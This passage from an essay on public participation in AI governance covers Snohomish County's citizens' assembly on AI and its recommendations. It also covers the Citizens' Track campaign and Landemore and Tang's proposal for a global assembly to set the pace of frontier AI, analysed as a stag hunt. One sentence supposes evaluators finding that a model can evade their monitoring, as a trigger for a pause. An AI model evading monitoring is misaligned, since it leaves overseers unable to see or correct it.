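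KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the group's three weekends in May and June. On the first, members heard from academics and other speakers and saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and Cora, which helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. One member asked why they were there if the county had already decided. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an AI operator, and drafted proposals. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred a limit of 5 per cent. Neither limit means much until somebody defines what counts as an error, as the housing statistician's figures of 11 and 27 per cent showed.

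No county employee spoke at the assembly because the county executive kept staff away to protect its independence. Nehring had suggested sending people from the IT department, and several members complained that they could not question the people they were writing rules for. Staff could have answered questions in an open session and then left the room, which would have protected the members' independence nearly as well.

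On the last weekend members voted anonymously. A recommendation needed 80 per cent support, and 35 of more than 50 passed.

- *Unanimous:* the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, considering the scale of the problem, accuracy and accountability.
- *Over 95 per cent:* the county should tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, and audit each system as often as its risk requires. If an algorithm's result harms a resident, an employee should check it and offer an appeal.
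- *At least 80 per cent:* humans should make all final decisions, staff should disclose when they use AI to answer emails, and residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks. An oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees should classify systems by risk.
- *Failed with 79 per cent:* the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job.

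If all 29 members voted, 23 votes made 79 per cent and one more would have carried the last proposal. A high threshold makes it hard for the council to dismiss what passes, but it also leaves the most divisive questions to the officials who would have decided them anyway. (Proposals with majority support did go into the final report, under a weaker label.)

The recommendation on appeals matters most for someone like a housing applicant. If a model ranked an applicant last, they could have an employee review the case, which is close to the administrative remedy that Himmelreich prefers to more participation.

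Members had less control over the agenda. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said that facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental harm of data centres. The facilitators replied that they had to keep to the remit, which covered what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own list in their spare time, and it went into the report as an appendix.

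### How the county responded

The council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out, which it would not, and why. That reply would satisfy the "consult" promise on the IAP2 spectrum even if the council rejected most of the list. Mead said in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that the council probably could not adopt everything, but he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away.

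Members were due to present their report on 8 July, and the council then formally recognised their work, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, but recognition does not commit the council to anything. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a summary for a November event with both sponsors, still gives the result as a number of recommendations and mentions no new county law. The council paused data-centre development for at least six months, according to Richmond's *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (2026), but that was in June, before it had received the report. The assembly is at L1 on the democracy levels because the council interprets the advice and writes any rules itself.

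Other assemblies have made broader recommendations. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a series of essays, includes Peter MacLeod's account of Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, which recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and transparency in algorithmic decisions. A county can change how its own staff use a chatbot, but only a national government can set up a regulator with power over the companies. The broader an assembly's recommendations, the more its influence depends on politicians who had no part in setting it up.

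### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring such assemblies into international AI governance. About thirty organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The campaign wants global deliberation among citizens and *community assemblies*, in which local people discuss how AI affects them, to be central to international decisions. The idea slightly predates the campaign. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, noted that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject.

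So far the campaign has mostly done preparatory work. It launched a white paper and held events in Geneva in July 2026, then published practical steps for including a citizens' track in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it was still asking for a place in those talks, and it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

The toolkit may prove important. If a hundred communities each choose their own question and recruitment method, a diplomat can quote whichever result suits her government. Shared questions and methods would make that harder, but they would also limit what each community could raise, as the remit did in Snohomish County.

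### Why Landemore and Tang want an assembly to set the pace

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, made a more ambitious proposal in September 2026. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* proposed that a global citizens' assembly should decide how fast the most capable models advance. They had argued together for random selection in AI governance since at least 2023, when they and Andrew Sorota published *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

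Landemore and Tang start from an apparent agreement. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues anyway because there are two races, one inside the other: companies fear losing to one another, and the American and Chinese governments fear losing to each other. American companies and officials use the fear of China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

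Landemore and Tang think this is a *stag hunt*. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he expects the others to leave. Many people would instead call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Invented payoffs for one lab show the difference.

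| What the lab does | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Races, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* to the lab. In the stag hunt, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the lab should slow down if *p* is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is always more than 4*p*, so the lab races even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

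So trust is enough in a stag hunt, but it has to be strong because one defector ruins the hunt. If a lab is 90 per cent sure that each of five rivals will cooperate, and they act independently, it can be only 59 per cent sure that all five will (0.9⁵), which is below two-thirds.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance, which requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The evaluators could verify and report whether a lab is keeping to the agreed pace. But the labs engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so they cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. The assembly could be the witness because it would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of labs and governments. Its authority would come from being believed, and nobody would have to put frontier AI under a single world power.

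The argument depends on the difference between the 3 and the 5 in the table. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the lead might end in ruin for everyone, including the leader. President Trump rejected a slowdown that same month, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. A government that believes this is in a prisoner's dilemma, and even a perfectly trustworthy assembly would not change that government's best move. Evidence of danger might change it, but the evaluators are better placed than the assembly to provide that evidence.

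### Whom the assembly could bind

An assembly whose power rests on trust can bind only those who agree to follow it. The labs could start without any government by each promising to keep to the assembly's limits as long as every other signatory did. That would put their pace of development at L3. A conditional promise suits a stag hunt because no lab risks slowing down alone for long. It does little to restrain a lab that refuses to sign or a government that orders its companies to go faster.

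The labs would also have to agree on what happens when the assembly is divided. Under Snohomish County's threshold of 80 per cent, 21 per cent of the members could keep the race going if labs were free to proceed until the assembly voted to slow them down, or stop it if labs needed the assembly's consent to proceed. Whoever chose between these rules would have as much influence over the pace as most of the members.

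Independence is also hard to reconcile with reaching large numbers of people. In August Landemore set out a plan for public involvement in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. According to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, she argues that the heads of AI companies may now be better placed than elected leaders to facilitate a global deliberation, since they could use their models to put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in one week. But if a company wrote the questions and summarised the answers, its rivals would have little reason to trust the results. The company could instead supply the software and leave both jobs to someone else.

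### Technical disputes and emergencies

Members of the assembly would hear conflicting claims about what a model can do. The jury studies found that ordinary people can follow expert evidence moderately well, but discussion among laypeople will not settle a disagreement between two evaluators about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Members could reasonably decide whether the burden of proof falls on a lab to show that its model is safe or on an evaluator to show that it is dangerous, because this is a choice about how cautious to be, which evaluators should not make alone.

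The assembly would still need information from the labs, whose staff know the models best. Snohomish County kept its staff out of its assembly to protect the members' independence, but as a result the members knew less about the systems they were judging. A global assembly could let company researchers testify and answer questions while its own technical advisers checked what they said.

Time is a harder constraint. In Snohomish County, eleven months passed between the council's vote and the final recommendations, even though the assembly covered only one county and worked in one language. As a partial solution, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits within which officials may act quickly, and could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

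To apply this to the pace of AI, an assembly would write a list of conditions for a pause in advance. It might decide that no lab may train a larger model once evaluators find that the current one can evade their monitoring. The evaluators could then trigger a pause the day they found this, without waiting for anyone to meet. But members can write conditions only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so they would need to meet regularly to revise the list.

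### Assemblies and elected governments

In *Public Participation in AI Governance With Hélène Landemore* (2026), a podcast with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, Landemore says that decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not be left solely to elected officials, experts and companies. Her view supports giving the public a share in those decisions, but it does not by itself show that an assembly should prevail when it disagrees with an elected government.

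Opinion polls provide some of that argument. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while their government refused to slow it. But the polls worded the question differently, and none of the percentages shows how much slower people want AI to go or what they would give up for it. Frazier (2026) makes a similar point in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, introducing an October interview in which Tang discusses assemblies. Frazier writes that polling gives only broad indications of how people might judge particular proposals. An assembly can work through the trade-offs that a poll leaves out, which is a good reason to hold one, but this reason would apply equally if the assembly only gave advice.

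The all-affected principle also covers people in Kenya or Peru, who have no vote in the United States or China but would share the consequences of a disaster. A global assembly would give some of them a voice. In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese. An American president could tell voters that a body with 4 per cent American membership was trying to slow down American companies, and that nobody had elected its members or could remove them. He could also ask whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government. Beijing might have doubts about an assembly funded by Western foundations. Such doubts would be especially damaging because the proposal relies on both sides finding the assembly credible.

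Lagerspetz's weaker version of the all-affected principle, which gives people a right to be heard instead of an equal vote, avoids most of these problems. Governments could agree to respond publicly to a global assembly's recommendations and give reasons, as the Snohomish council was expected to do. This would give people outside the two leading countries a formal way to question the pace, though it would not stop a race by itself. American voters could also compare their government's answer with what they had told the pollsters.
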